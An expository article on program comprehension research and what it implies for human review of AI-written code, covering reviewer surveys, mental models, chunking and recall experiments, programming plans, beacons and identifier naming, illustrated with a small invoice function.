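# Program comprehension and the expertise needed to review AI-written code

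## Code review and the study of how people read programs

Program comprehension means working out what a program does, how and why, from its code and documentation. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied it since the 1970s, because programmers spend much of their time on code that other people wrote. It has become more important as AI writes more of the code. A coding agent, an AI system that edits files, runs programs and proposes whole changes on its own, can quickly produce more code than a person can comfortably read.

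Most of that reading takes place in code review. A codebase is the full set of files from which a team builds its software. Programmers usually edit their own copies and propose their edits as a change to the shared version. Software displays the change as a diff, which marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign. The diff below alters a function that goes through a customer's invoices one by one and adds up the unpaid ones.

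```
  def amount_owed(invoices):
      total = 0
      for invoice in invoices:
-         if not invoice.paid:
+         if not invoice.paid and invoice.overdue:
              total = total + invoice.amount
      return total
```

The new line makes the function count only invoices whose due date has passed, as the author intended. But a customer with a bill due next week still owes the money, so the function's name no longer fits. If another part of the program uses the same total to decide how much credit a customer may have, it will now grant too much. The diff doesn't show this problem, so a reader has to know, or find out, where else the program uses the function.

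In code review, someone reads a proposed change and decides whether to accept it into the codebase. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, describe the usual process. The author opens a pull request containing the diff and a description of it. The author or a tool picks one or more reviewers, who read the changed lines and attach comments. The author replies and revises, and the process repeats until the reviewers accept the change or someone closes the pull request. The practice grew out of code inspection, a more formal procedure with structured meetings and fixed roles. Reviewers look for defects, but they also learn how the codebase is changing. Houck (2026), in *What are code reviews even for?*, counts teaching junior engineers among the purposes that teams tend to forget.

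### From writing code to reviewing it

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes 75% or more of their new code, according to Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*. Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen (2025), in *Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants for Code Comprehension*, describe a shift in programmers' work from writing code to understanding, refining and integrating code that a model has generated.

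Some of the most detailed figures on code volume come from Meta, where engineers call a proposed change a diff and say that it "lands" when it joins the codebase. Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) report in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* that the significant lines of code in each human-landed diff rose by 105.9% over one year. The number of diffs per developer per month rose by 51%, and they attribute more than 80% of that rise to agentic AI. If both trends hold for the same diffs, each developer now submits about three times as much code as a year earlier. Reviewers have not kept pace. The share of diffs reviewed within 24 hours is falling, and some large groups had thousands of diffs waiting for review. Meta has responded with a system that approves certain low-risk changes without a human reader, which is part of a wider dispute over whether people must read code at all.

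Other data support this. Analysts at DX, the developer-productivity company whose newsletter carries Houck's article, found that the median pull request had grown by 64%. In the leading open-source AI projects that Bodkin and colleagues studied, output rose while human reviewers wrote fewer comments per line of code.

Newman and colleagues surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Among those who had worked as developers before AI-assisted coding, 56% said that keeping up with reviews had become harder and 22% that it had become easier. Oversized changes had become more frequent for 60% and less frequent for 13%. Almost half (47%) said that they now had to settle more often for a less thorough review than they wanted, while 19% said this happened less often. Similarly, 49% more often met an author who could not explain or justify the change, and 26% less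 often. One interviewee asked an author about a choice in the code and was told that "AI just did this and I left it like that". Developers who used AI to help them review reported no less trouble keeping up.

These are self-reports from one company, and only 9% of the people approached gave usable answers, so those with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. Respondents also reported some improvement, with 47% saying that descriptions lacked necessary context less often than before and 20% saying more often. The median respondent spent six to ten hours a week on review. In earlier research that Houck cites, developers put the ideal at about 7% of their time, or under three hours of a forty-hour week.

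Longer queues would matter less if reviewers still understood the code they approved. LeadDev, a software-engineering publisher, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe about this, and 325 completed the survey. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 82% of respondents said developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before it was merged. But only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. Another 58% said they understood the intent but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked that the code ran and passed its tests. The survey was sponsored by CodeRabbit, which sells AI review tools and so benefits from the impression that human reviewers are struggling.

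Sponsorship aside, the 26% figure also needs careful reading because it measures confidence. Reviewers can be confident in a mistaken understanding or doubt an adequate one, and the comparison with human-written code doesn't show how well they understood their colleagues' changes. Measuring that understanding requires a test, and designing one requires some account of what it means to understand a program.

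### Mental models and the study of comprehension

The usual account is that a reader builds a mental model of the program. *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution* (von Mayrhauser and Vans, 1995) defines this as an "internal, working representation of the software under consideration", which may be complete or incomplete. The model may also be wrong. People use it to explain what a system does and to predict what it will do next, according to *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (Heinonen, Lehtelä and colleagues, 2022), a review of 187 papers. To predict that the new line will disturb the credit limits, a reviewer needs a good model of the invoicing program that extends beyond the function.

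Von Mayrhauser and Vans also distinguished two kinds of knowledge that readers use. General knowledge, such as programming languages and common algorithms, carries over from job to job. Software-specific knowledge concerns one program and grows as the person reads it. In the invoice example, anybody who can program will see what the new condition does, but only somebody who knows this codebase, or searches it, will think of the credit limits.

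Nobody can observe a mental model directly. In *Source Code Comprehension*, Wyrich (2023) imagines a museum visitor who studies a printed program for half a minute, senses a rhythm in it and declares that he understands it. A software engineer would doubt him, but few researchers have said what he would have to do to show that he understood. Most experimenters have not defined comprehension, so its meaning in their studies depends on the tasks they chose.

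Researchers developed several theories of program comprehension early in the field's history. *A brief history of the human centric study of programming languages* (Church and Blackwell, 2023) traces the study of programming languages from the programmer's side back at least fifty years. Wyrich begins his own history in 1978 with Ruven Brooks, who proposed that readers guess what a program does and then refine the guess. A year later, Ben Shneiderman and Richard Mayer described the opposite process, in which readers group statements into larger and larger units, or chunks. In 1983 Brooks introduced the term "beacons" for features of code that help readers test their guesses. Other researchers in the 1980s added "plans", the stored patterns that experienced programmers recognise. Nancy Pennington distinguished a reader's mental model of how the code runs from their model of what it is for.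 Von Mayrhauser and Vans combined these ideas into a single model in 1995, and no later theory has had comparable influence.

The number of experiments still grew, but they had little connection to the theories. Heinonen and colleagues found that the literature was scattered and lacked an agreed vocabulary, and that many studies did not build on earlier results. Much of what researchers believe about how people read programs therefore rests on work from the 1980s that used short programs. In 1995, von Mayrhauser and Vans were already asking whether such results would hold for large programs.

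### How researchers measure understanding

*40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) is the fullest inventory of methods. It covers 95 experiments, published between 1979 and 2019, in which people had to understand a concrete piece of code, and records what the participants had to do. The table shows how some of these tasks would look for the new version of the invoice function. Many experiments used more than one task, so the counts overlap.

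| Task | Example | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about the code | What comes out for a customer with no invoices? | 33 |
| Work out the output | Of three unpaid invoices, for 10, 20 and 30, only the first is overdue. What is the total? | 26 |
| Summarise the code | State in a sentence what the function does | 22 |
| Rate how understandable the code is | Give it a mark from 1 to 5 | 10 |
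| Recall the code | Write it down again from memory | 7 |
| Find a fault | Notice that the word "not" is missing | 7 |
| Fix a fault | Put the word back | 3 |
| Extend or restructure the code | Leave out invoices that the customer disputes | 5 |
| Record a trace | Write down the value of the total after each invoice | 1 |

Recall is a doubtful measure of program comprehension. Early researchers liked the task because understanding a program's structure helps a reader remember its lines. But a person can recite a function without knowing its purpose, or know the purpose and forget the wording. Wyrich and colleagues add that lines people fail to recall may break the usual conventions without being hard to understand.

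Working out the output requires tracing, which means following by hand the values the program holds at each step. A reader can trace the invoice function to the right answer, 10, without ever considering that the number stands for a debt. Summaries have the opposite weakness, since a participant may take the summary from the function's name without checking that the code matches it, and for the changed function above that summary would be wrong. Questions can test both kinds of knowledge, but experimenters seldom based theirs on a theory of what a mental model contains, so a score may reflect an understanding of how the code runs, of what it is for, or an unknown mixture of the two.

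Fault-finding looks most like a reviewer's job. In one experiment that Wyrich and colleagues describe, Johannes Hofmeister and co-authors timed professional developers as they searched short pieces of code for a defect. The developers were quicker when the names in the code were whole words than when they were abbreviations or single letters. But noticing a missing "not" shows only that a person understood one line. Someone told to find a defect also knows that there is one, while a reviewer doesn't know whether there is.

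Tasks in which people fix, extend or restructure a program are closer to daily work, but they measure more than reading because participants must also devise and write a solution. If a study uses such tasks to test whether writing code makes people better readers, the tasks will favour people who have practised writing, regardless of how well they read.

Ratings are easy to collect and record what participants think of the code or of themselves. Of the 95 experiments, 27 gathered personal opinions and seven relied on them alone. LeadDev's question about confidence also falls into this category.

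The use of physiological measures has grown fastest, and more than a quarter of the papers from 2010 to 2019 used them. Eye trackers record where a reader looks and for how long. Electroencephalography measures the brain's electrical activity, and functional magnetic resonance imaging tracks blood oxygen to show which regions are active. With these methods, researchers can observe reading as it happens, which they can't do with questionnaires. However, a long gaze may mean either careful thought or confusion, and a brain scan cannot show whether the reader reached the right conclusion. Some of these experiments also need code that fits on one screen, so they cannot capture the search through other files that the invoice change requires. Wyrich and colleagues consider most of this work so far to be feasibility studies.

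Wyrich reports that the few studies that have checked overwhelmingly conclude that common measures of comprehension do not correlate with each other. This suggests that the methods do not all measure the same thing. It is therefore safest to interpret a finding that some habit or tool "improves comprehension" as a finding about the task used in the experiment.

The participants and materials also limit what these experiments can show. The median experiment had 34 participants. Just over half of the papers used only students, and fewer than one in ten used only professionals. Researchers wrote their own code samples in 38 studies and used proprietary industrial code in three. The samples were short. One team limited them to between 3 and 24 lines, and another considered 50 to 100 lines ideal. None of the listed tasks involved deciding whether to accept a change to an existing program, though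 Wyrich and colleagues were looking for experiments on comprehension, not studies of review. None of the 95 studies examined the consequences of understanding, so they cannot show that people who comprehend code better make better decisions about it.

### What reviewers need and how they come by it

The worry about AI-written code and its reviewers raises two questions, and evidence on one does not settle the other. The first is what a reviewer must be able to do. To review the invoice change, a reviewer must recognise what the new condition does, notice that the name no longer fits, and suspect that other parts of the program depend on the old behaviour. Some of this takes general skill and some takes knowledge of the particular codebase. Reviewers may need the two in different proportions when neither they nor the person submitting the change wrote the code.

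The other question is what kind of practice produces the ability. Today's experienced reviewers are poor evidence because they learned to read code while also writing it. The developers whom Newman and colleagues interviewed had a median of 14 years in the profession, and all had reviewed code professionally before AI-written changes reached them. If their skill came from writing code, people who start out reviewing generated code may never acquire it. But review could itself be the training if the skill came from reading code, questioning it and having colleagues correct their judgements. That would depend on what newcomers learn from reviews, and 62% of the developers in the survey said that reviews now feel less like an occasion for mentoring than they used to.

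## How experts hold code in memory

Researchers first studied skill in reading code by testing memory. They gave people a short program to study, took it away and counted how many lines each person could write down. Experienced programmers recalled far more than beginners, even though short-term memory is small for everybody. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put its limit at about seven chunks. A chunk is whatever a person handles as one unit, so its size depends on what that person already knows. For example, someone who recognizes 1969 as the year of the first Moon landing can remember its digits as one chunk instead of four.

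Programmers can do the same with code. The body of the invoice function, before anyone changed it, looked like this:

```
total = 0
for invoice in invoices:
    if not invoice.paid:
        total = total + invoice.amount
return total
```

A beginner may have to remember separately that a variable starts at zero, that a loop visits each invoice, that a condition lets some through, that the loop adds something and that a value comes out at the end. An experienced programmer sees the sum of the unpaid invoices, which takes up one place in memory and leaves room for other thoughts, such as where else the sum is used.

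### From lines to meaning

Shneiderman and Mayer (1979), in *Syntactic/Semantic Interactions in Programmer Behavior*, made chunking part of a general model of how people read, write, debug and learn to program. The model has three stores. Short-term memory receives whatever the reader is attending to and does little with it. Long-term memory keeps permanent knowledge and has no fixed limit. Between the two lies working memory, where the reader combines new lines with old knowledge and builds something from both. (Many psychologists now use "working memory" for the small, limited store as well.)

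Long-term memory contains two kinds of knowledge about programming. Syntactic knowledge covers the details of a particular language, such as where the semicolons go. People learn it by rote, forget it easily and confuse one language with another. Shneiderman and Mayer noticed that students who moved from FORTRAN to Pascal kept leaving out the colon that Pascal requires in an assignment. Semantic knowledge is largely independent of any language and comes in levels. The lowest level is knowing what an assignment does. The next levels are small techniques, such as swapping two values or adding up a list, and then whole methods of searching and sorting. The highest is knowledge of an application such as airline reservations. The distinction between syntactic and semantic knowledge would explain why a second programming language is usually much easier to learn than the first, since the learner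 already has the concepts and needs only new notation.

Reading the invoice function would go roughly as follows. A few lines enter short-term memory and pass into working memory. The reader uses syntactic knowledge to recognise that `for` opens a loop containing the indented lines, and semantic knowledge to recognise that a variable that starts at zero and grows on each pass is a running total. The lines that produce the total become one chunk, and the condition that restricts it to unpaid invoices becomes another. The reader then joins these chunks into "adds up the unpaid invoices" and, with some knowledge of business, arrives at "works out what the customer owes".

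Shneiderman and Mayer called the result "internal semantics". It has layers, and a reader can understand one without another. For example, a reader may know that a program sorts records without knowing how, or follow every statement without noticing that together they sort records. Internal semantics does not include the wording of the code. A programmer who has formed it can easily explain the program to a colleague or rewrite it in another language.

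According to the model, chunking should be easier when related lines are next to each other. In one test, 30 students of assembly language, a notation close to the machine's own instructions, received one of three versions of the same program. Students averaged 89.5 out of 100 on a comprehension test when the program was divided into subroutines with clear purposes, 77.3 when it was a single block, and 67.9 when it was divided at arbitrary points. With only ten students per version, the difference was not statistically significant. Another 39 students, who were learning a different assembly language, scored lowest on the well-divided version (47.8, against 60.8 for the single block and 57.8 for the arbitrary pieces), but these differences were not significant either. Shneiderman and Mayer attributed this result to the teaching, because the second instructor had not emphasised subroutines.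 If they were right, good structure helps only readers who already know that kind of structure. That agrees with the model, but they offered the explanation after seeing the scores.

### Recalling normal and scrambled programs

The model grew out of a recall experiment that Shneiderman had published in 1976, which borrowed its design from research on chess players. The 79 participants, who ranged from people who had never programmed to experienced professionals, tried to memorise two FORTRAN programs of about 20 statements each. One program was in working order and the other had its lines shuffled. The non-programmers did about equally badly on both. The professionals also did badly on the shuffled program but recalled the working one very well.

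When the professionals made mistakes, what they wrote still did the same job as the original. They would swap two statements, for example, or replace one variable name with another throughout. Shneiderman and Mayer concluded that the professionals had remembered what the program did rather than its text, and had then written a program that did it.

In *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers*, McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues (1981) repeated the comparison at three skill levels. Their 53 participants were 24 beginners at the start of a first course in ALGOL W, 23 intermediates who had just finished that course, and six experts who taught the language. Half of each group saw a 31-line program in its normal order, and the other half saw its lines scrambled. Everyone had five attempts, each with two minutes to study the program and three minutes to write it down.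 A line counted as recalled only if it was correct word for word and in the right relative order. The table shows how many people recalled certain lines of the normal version on the fifth attempt. The last row comes from adding up the recall rates for all 31 lines.

| Line | Experts (3) | Intermediates (12) | Beginners (12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The opening word, `BEGIN` | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Start of a loop that reads in a table of numbers | 3 | 10 | 0 |
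| Middle line of a swap between two values | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Average number of lines recalled | about 18 | about 13 | about 7 |

After one course, intermediates could apparently recognise the loop but not the swap. With the scrambled version, beginners again recalled about seven lines. Experts who saw this version recalled roughly half as many lines as those who saw the normal order, and their lead over beginners was no longer statistically significant.

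Experts lost most of their lead in recall when a program's lines were scrambled. Scrambling destroys the relationships between lines but leaves each line intact, so it should do little harm to someone who remembers lines one at a time. If experts simply had better memories or took in symbols faster, they should have kept their lead. The loss suggests that the lead came from knowing patterns that ordinary programs contain. This kind of expertise therefore helps only to the extent that the code matches patterns the reader has learned.

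Experts' lead in recall may also come partly from good guessing. McKeithen and colleagues point out that a person who knows that `BEGIN` goes with `END` can either look for the second word or assume it is there and write it down. A correct guess scores the same as a memory in a recall test, but a reviewer who assumes that a line is there may not notice when it is missing.

A more obvious weakness is that each version had only three experts, though the comparison between intermediates and beginners included more people and had a similar result. The experts' lead in the normal version also grew from one attempt to the next, whereas in chess and the board game Go most of the experts' lead appeared at the first glance. McKeithen and colleagues suggest that a player can recognise groups of pieces immediately, while even an expert programmer needs several looks to work out a program's functions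 and overall structure.

### What experts group together

People tend to recall one group of items before starting the next, so recall order gives some idea of what their chunks contain. In 1981, Beth Adelson showed expert and novice programmers single lines of code in random order and asked them to recall the lines. According to the *Extended Online Appendix* to a systematic review of comprehension research, novices organised the lines by syntax, and experts organised them by their function in a program. For example, a novice might put all the loops together, while an expert would put a loop with the other lines needed to sort a list. Détienne reports in *Expert Programming Knowledge* (1990) that Adelson's experts also grouped lines with similar procedures, so they still paid attention to how the code ran.

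To study such groups more closely, McKeithen and colleagues ran a second experiment in which 22 people learned 21 of ALGOL W's keywords and recited them 25 times. Words counted as a chunk only if a person recited them together every time. Seven of the eight experts kept IF, THEN and ELSE together, compared with one of the eight beginners. All the experts paired CASE with OF, but no beginner did. Beginners relied on general memory tricks, such as grouping words by length or making up little stories, and one intermediate programmer learned the entire list in alphabetical order.

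The experts' groupings differed from the beginners' in content and resembled one another more, but they did not have significantly more levels or a significantly tighter order. That similarity among experts fits the idea that they have learned a common set of useful associations. Iris Vessey's 1987 study complicates this idea, because her experts also outperformed novices at recall but their knowledge structures varied greatly. McKeithen and colleagues found that experts organise these words in a certain way, but acknowledged that this does not prove that the organisation makes anyone an expert.

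### Plans and rules of discourse

In the early 1980s, Elliot Soloway's group at Yale tried to describe what experts' chunks contain. In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Soloway and Ehrlich proposed that experts have two types of programming knowledge. Programming plans are "generic program fragments that represent stereotypic action sequences in programming". Rules of discourse are the conventions programmers follow when combining plans into programs.

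A plan is like a form with blanks to fill in. Détienne gives the example of a counter, which records how often something happens, starts at zero, goes up by one each time, and belongs inside a loop. A reader who recognises one of these parts can infer the rest. In her experiments, experienced programmers who saw the declaration of a whole-number variable named `I` expected a loop further down, so the name served as a beacon. The variable `total` in the invoice function is part of a similar plan, the running total.

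Rules of discourse let readers trust such inferences. One rule is that a variable's name should reflect its function. The edited invoice function breaks a similar rule because its name is outdated. Von Mayrhauser and Vans list several more. A program should contain no dead code, meaning code that has no effect. A variable should receive its later values in the same way as its first one. A program should test only for conditions that can be true.

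In *Tacit Programming Knowledge* (1982), Soloway and Ehrlich wrote two programs, one in which the last two rules agree and one in which they conflict. The programs are in Pascal, where `:=` gives a variable a value and `Read(N)` takes a value for N from the program's input. Both print a square root ten times and have a line missing. The only difference is that the second begins with `N := 0`.

```
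N := 0;                      { second version only }
for I := 1 to 10 do
  begin
    ______________________
    if N < 0 then N := -N;
    writeln(sqrt(N))
  end
```

Participants had to supply the line they thought best completed the program, without knowing what the program was for. In the first version, the main clue is a test for negative N, which protects the square root from numbers it cannot handle. Nobody would include the test unless N could be negative, so N probably comes from outside, and the missing line is `Read(N)`. The second version has the same test, but N has already received a value by assignment. By the rule about later values, the missing line should now be another assignment, such as `N := N + 1`. Neither line is satisfactory, because reading N from outside makes the opening `N := 0` useless, while counting up from zero means N can never fail the test for negative numbers.

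Advanced programmers chose `Read(N)` about equally often in both versions, but novices chose it significantly less often in the second, where many followed the opening assignment instead. Novices spent about the same time reading each version. Advanced programmers read the first version faster than novices did, but the second significantly more slowly. They seem to have stopped to resolve a clash that the novices, who knew fewer conventions, did not notice.

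The 1984 experiments used the same method more extensively, with "plan-like" programs that followed the conventions and "unplan-like" ones that broke them. Détienne reports that experts did better than novices overall and that both groups did better on the plan-like versions, but breaking the conventions lowered the experts' performance more. When experts made errors on an unplan-like program, they tended to supply the line that would have been right in a conventional one. Scrambling had left experts with little to recognise because it destroyed the program's order, whereas an unplan-like program still looks familiar, so experts can mistake it for a conventional one.

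This method is somewhat circular. In the second square-root program, `N := N + 1` produces a working program that prints the roots of the numbers from one to ten, but it counts as the less expert answer because it ignores what the test for negative numbers implies about the author's intentions. The experiment therefore measures whether readers share Soloway and Ehrlich's conventions, which differs from measuring whether they can work out what a program does. Reviewers need both abilities, especially when judging whether an odd line is deliberate.

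### Experts and small faults

Programmers who remember what a program means and reconstruct its lines from that meaning can recall lines that were never there. Détienne saw this in experts who had to recall a program they had just checked for errors. One wrote down a "while" loop where the program had used a "repeat" loop. Most participants had expected "while" when they read that part. One remembered a separate subprogram for creating stock records, which stock management software often has but this program did not.

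The same habit can make experts miss errors. In an earlier debugging experiment, Détienne found that experts had difficulty detecting some errors where they strongly expected a particular value, because they assumed the right value was there and did not check. She thinks this is more likely when people read their own programs, since they have firm expectations of what they wrote. That is a good reason to have somebody else review a change, but her participants were reading another person's code, so a second reader can still miss these errors.

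In a 1984 study, Adelson found that novices did better than experts on questions about a program's concrete details. She gave both groups either a program or a flow chart to study, then asked comprehension questions. Some flow charts were abstract and showed what the program did, while others were concrete and showed how it did it. She also varied the task, with debugging as the concrete one. She proposed that novices did better because they form concrete representations of a program, whereas experts form abstract ones.

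If the word "not" were missing from `if not invoice.paid`, the invoice function would add up the invoices that the customer had already paid. A reviewer who had taken in the name, the loop and the running total might well still conclude that it "adds up what the customer owes", as the author intended. A novice working through the condition word by word has a fair chance of catching this error, but would be much less likely to catch the problem with the credit limits, which isn't visible in any one line.

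Adelson's result doesn't justify giving reviews to beginners. Her participants answered questions after studying a program, whereas a reviewer can go back to the code at any time, but needs a reason to do so. An expert who wants to find small faults probably has to read the conditions and boundary values deliberately, separately from understanding the change, because they can feel they understand its purpose before paying any attention to the details.

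### How well the theory holds up

The programs in these experiments were so short that readers could see all the parts of a plan close together. In larger programs, those parts are often far apart. Stanley Letovsky and Soloway called such plans "delocalized plans" and showed in 1986 how hard they make a program to understand. That same year, Robert Rist asked people to mark groups of lines that "did the same thing". Experts grouped lines almost entirely by plan, but according to Détienne they used plans less when the programs were complex and fell back on the structure of loops and conditions. Chunking by plan thus seems to describe how experts read short, familiar code, but only part of how they read larger programs.

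The experts in these studies did not always have much experience. McKeithen's experts had more than 2,000 hours of programming experience, about one year of full-time work, and averaged just over 400 hours in ALGOL W. Findings about them may not apply to reviewers with a decade or more of experience, whose plans could be richer or different.

It is also uncertain how general the plans are. The *Extended Online Appendix* describes a 1988 debugging study by David Gilmore and Thomas Green, who concluded that plans are specific to a programming language. In 1990, Simon Davies found that among programmers with similar experience, those with a background in program design used plans more. He concluded that plans are not necessarily a mark of expertise and may partly reflect what a programmer was taught. His other experiment that year, in which participants picked the fragment that completed a program,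 gives more support to the Yale account. Experts and intermediates both used plans, though intermediates had more trouble accessing them, and only experts used the rules of discourse.

The other weak point is the use of recall to measure comprehension. Shneiderman and Mayer wrote that researchers still had to validate this measure, and they offered some evidence of their own. Sixty students received a 26-line program with either one block of comments at the top describing the whole program or many small comments on individual lines. The students with the overall description modified the program better and recalled more of it. This shows that the same comments helped with both tasks, but not that the individuals who recalled most had understood best.

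Some later results support using recall in this way. In 1986 Andrew Schmidt had participants read a program one line at a time, then recall it and answer questions about it, and the *Extended Online Appendix* counts his findings as support. Freeman, in *The Organization and Character of Programmers' Knowledge Concerning Software Bugs*, compared six professionals, ten students and nine people who had never programmed. The professionals did not recall significantly more than the students, but they recalled items in significantly larger chunks. With only six professionals, the study could easily have missed a real difference in quantity. Even so, the number of lines people recall looks like a cruder sign of expertise than how they group them.

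## Reading from expectation

In Ruven Brooks's 1983 theory, readers start with a guess about what a program is for, predict what code it must contain and then look for that code, whereas Shneiderman and Mayer's readers build up meaning from lines of code. Brooks's top-down comprehension can be much faster than reading every line, because readers can move on once they find the code they expected. But readers who already believe they know what a program does may overlook signs that they are wrong.

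### Brooks's theory

Brooks began with how people write programs. A programmer starts with a real-world problem and translates it through several domains of knowledge until it becomes code. Von Mayrhauser and Vans give the example of a company that wants to keep the right amount of stock. The problem domain contains physical goods with a size, a cost and a quantity. To calculate the cost of holding the goods, the programmer needs accounting rules, which determine whether to include overheads such as storage. The programmer then turns those rules into arithmetic, and the arithmetic into statements in a programming language. At each step, the programmer has to know how things in one domain correspond to things in the next.

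The finished code contains only the last step, so a reader has to reconstruct the others. Tiemens (1989), in *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension*, describes Brooks's theory of how this happens. As soon as readers know anything about a program, often just its name, they form a primary hypothesis, such as "this program produces invoices". What they know about invoicing then leads them to narrower hypotheses, such as that the program must look up prices and add them up. They usually follow one line of hypotheses down to the details before starting another, and their reason for reading affects which line they choose. Someone correcting the layout of a printed invoice may never think about how the program calculates the total.

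A hypothesis eventually becomes specific enough that the reader knows what code would confirm it. The reader then scans the program for that code and, when they find it, treats those lines as explained. In Brooks's theory, a reader fully understands a program when they have found code for every hypothesis and explained every line.

In the invoice function from earlier, the name `amount_owed` is enough for a reader to form a primary hypothesis. A reader who knows about bills will expect the function to go through the invoices, leave out the paid ones and add up the rest. In the original version, the reader can confirm all these expectations within seconds. The edited version meets them too, but none of them explains the new condition, `and invoice.overdue`.

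According to von Mayrhauser and Vans, a hypothesis can fail in three ways:

- The reader cannot find code to support it. Someone might expect the function to subtract refunds and find no subtraction.
- The same code fits several hypotheses. A total of overdue invoices could be for a credit check or for a reminder letter.
- Some of the code has no explanation. If the function is supposed to add up everything the customer owes, there is no reason to check whether an invoice is overdue.

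The reader can then either look for a better hypothesis or reinterpret the code to suit the existing one. Tiemens expects most readers to reinterpret the code, because people can rarely think of many hypotheses that explain the same behaviour. If a program prints numbers in ascending order, a reader is unlikely to stop believing that it sorts them just because the sorting code is hard to find. Similarly, a reviewer of the invoice change might decide that "owed" must mean "due by now" and approve the change without thinking about credit limits.

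The theory also explains why two people can find the same program difficult in different ways. Knowledge of the real-world problem improves a reader's early, general hypotheses, while knowledge of programming helps the reader find the code that confirms them. An accountant who programs a little may quickly guess what the invoice program has to do but struggle to find the code that does it. An experienced programmer who is new to the business may have the opposite problem.

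Some evidence suggests that programmers do read like this. In 1991 Koenemann and Robertson asked experienced programmers to think aloud while they modified a program. The *Extended Online Appendix* reports that they worked mainly top-down. They read from the bottom up when a hypothesis failed, when they had none, or when the code was directly relevant to their modification. They therefore read carefully only where they already thought it mattered, which is efficient only if they chose the right places.

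### Beacons

The code that readers scan for is a beacon. The usual example is a swap inside a loop, as in this piece of Python:

```
for i in range(len(a)):
    for j in range(len(a) - 1):
        if a[j] > a[j + 1]:
            a[j], a[j + 1] = a[j + 1], a[j]
```

The third line checks whether two neighbouring values are in the wrong order, and the fourth swaps them. None of the names is informative, but an experienced programmer who sees a comparison and a swap inside a pair of loops will probably conclude that the code sorts a list, without needing to follow any values through the loops. A name can also suggest what code does, so a procedure called `Sort` is a beacon too.

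Readers scanning for one beacon may also notice an unusually strong one they did not need, and Tiemens writes that they then tend to form a hypothesis to explain it. But a beacon only makes a hypothesis more probable. Swapping values suggests a sort, for example, but programs also swap values to undo an earlier change or to reverse a list.

Susan Wiedenbeck tested whether experts pay special attention to beacons. In a 1986 experiment that Tiemens describes, experts and novices briefly studied a program and then recalled it. Experts recalled 77% of the beacon lines and 47% of the other lines. Novices recalled 13% of the beacon lines and 30% of the others, but this difference was not statistically significant, and the choice of lines can explain it. Some of the other lines were easy to recall because they contained only `begin` or `end`. Many of the beacons were deep inside the program, and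 novices remembered the top best.

As in other recall experiments, the experts may have guessed some of the lines. If so, their high score would show that they knew the program's purpose, but not that the beacons had led them to it.

A better test is to change the beacons and see whether readers reach a different conclusion, as Wiedenbeck (1991) did in *The Initial Stage of Program Comprehension*. The *Extended Online Appendix* summarises her experiments. In one, novice and advanced programmers studied programs whose beacons were either intact or disguised. In another, some programs contained a false beacon, which suggested a purpose the program did not have. Participants described what each program did, rated their confidence and recalled the code. Readers needed less close study and mental simulation when they had beacons, and advanced programmers relied on them more than novices did. False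 beacons tended to mislead readers about the program's purpose.

In these studies the researchers chose the beacons themselves. *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers* (Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck, 2002) investigated which lines readers actually use. Forty-five programmers rated how likely various lines were to come from a program for binary search, a method that finds a value in an ordered list by checking the middle and discarding the half that cannot contain it. They gave the highest rating to the line containing the function's name, `binarysearch`. They also rated `mid := (high + low) div 2` higher than `m := (x + y) div 2`, although both lines calculate a midpoint. Advanced programmers were more sceptical of the single-letter version than intermediates were, perhaps because they knew that many other programs average two numbers.

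Another 30 programmers had to say which of three programs a line came from. The advanced group was right about as often as the intermediates (66% against 63%) but answered significantly faster. In a final experiment, Crosby and colleagues tracked the eyes of 19 people as they read a binary search. After adjustment for length, novices looked about equally at each kind of statement, while experienced programmers concentrated on the complex statements, including one that does not appear in common versions of the algorithm.

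Crosby and colleagues concluded that the complex statements were probably beacons for the experienced group. But beacons are supposed to save effort, and experienced readers spent the most effort on these lines. These readers may have stopped there because the code was difficult or did not match the version they knew. Noone and Mooney's study of 24 participants, *Beacons and Novice Programming Comprehension* (2019), has a similar problem. They identified possible beacons, such as the line that adds a value to a running total, from where participants who answered correctly had looked. But participants had to choose the program's output, so they would have needed to study that line whether or not it was a beacon.

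### Brain imaging and mental effort

If beacons save effort, brain scans might show the saving. Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Neural Efficiency of Program Comprehension*, used functional magnetic resonance imaging to compare two ways of reading short pieces of Java. Some pieces were unfamiliar and had uninformative names, so the 11 participants had to work through the statements to find the output. Participants had studied versions of the other pieces beforehand, and had to decide whether each piece did the same job as one of those. Several brain regions involved in language and in combining information were significantly less active when participants read the familiar code.

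Siegmund and colleagues concluded that beacons make comprehension easier, but the two conditions they compared also differed in the task and in whether participants had seen the code before. Either difference could account for the result. The same experiment included a more direct test, in which each familiar piece of code came in versions with and without beacons. For example, the researchers removed a beacon by changing the function name `arrayAverage` to `ayyaoAwyyaky`. Brain activity did not differ significantly between the versions.

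The scans show that reading familiar code in a recognition task takes less brain activity than working through unfamiliar code, but they do not show that beacons are useless. The altered version of that function still contained variables called `sum` and `average`, which reveal its purpose. Participants may also have recognised code they had just studied without needing to understand it, as Siegmund and colleagues acknowledge. With only 11 participants, the study could easily have missed a small effect.

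### Good names and misleading names

Experiments on names give clearer evidence about beacons, because a researcher can change every name in a program without changing what the program does. In an experiment by Hofmeister and co-authors, developers found defects 19% faster when names were whole words, a figure that *RENAS* (2024) cites. *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve* compared short names with longer, more descriptive ones. Its 88 Java developers found a logic error about 14% faster with the descriptive names, and their reading changed direction less often. The advantage disappeared when they only had to find a syntax error, such as a missing bracket, which they could do without understanding the program. The descriptive names therefore seem to have helped with meaning and not just legibility.

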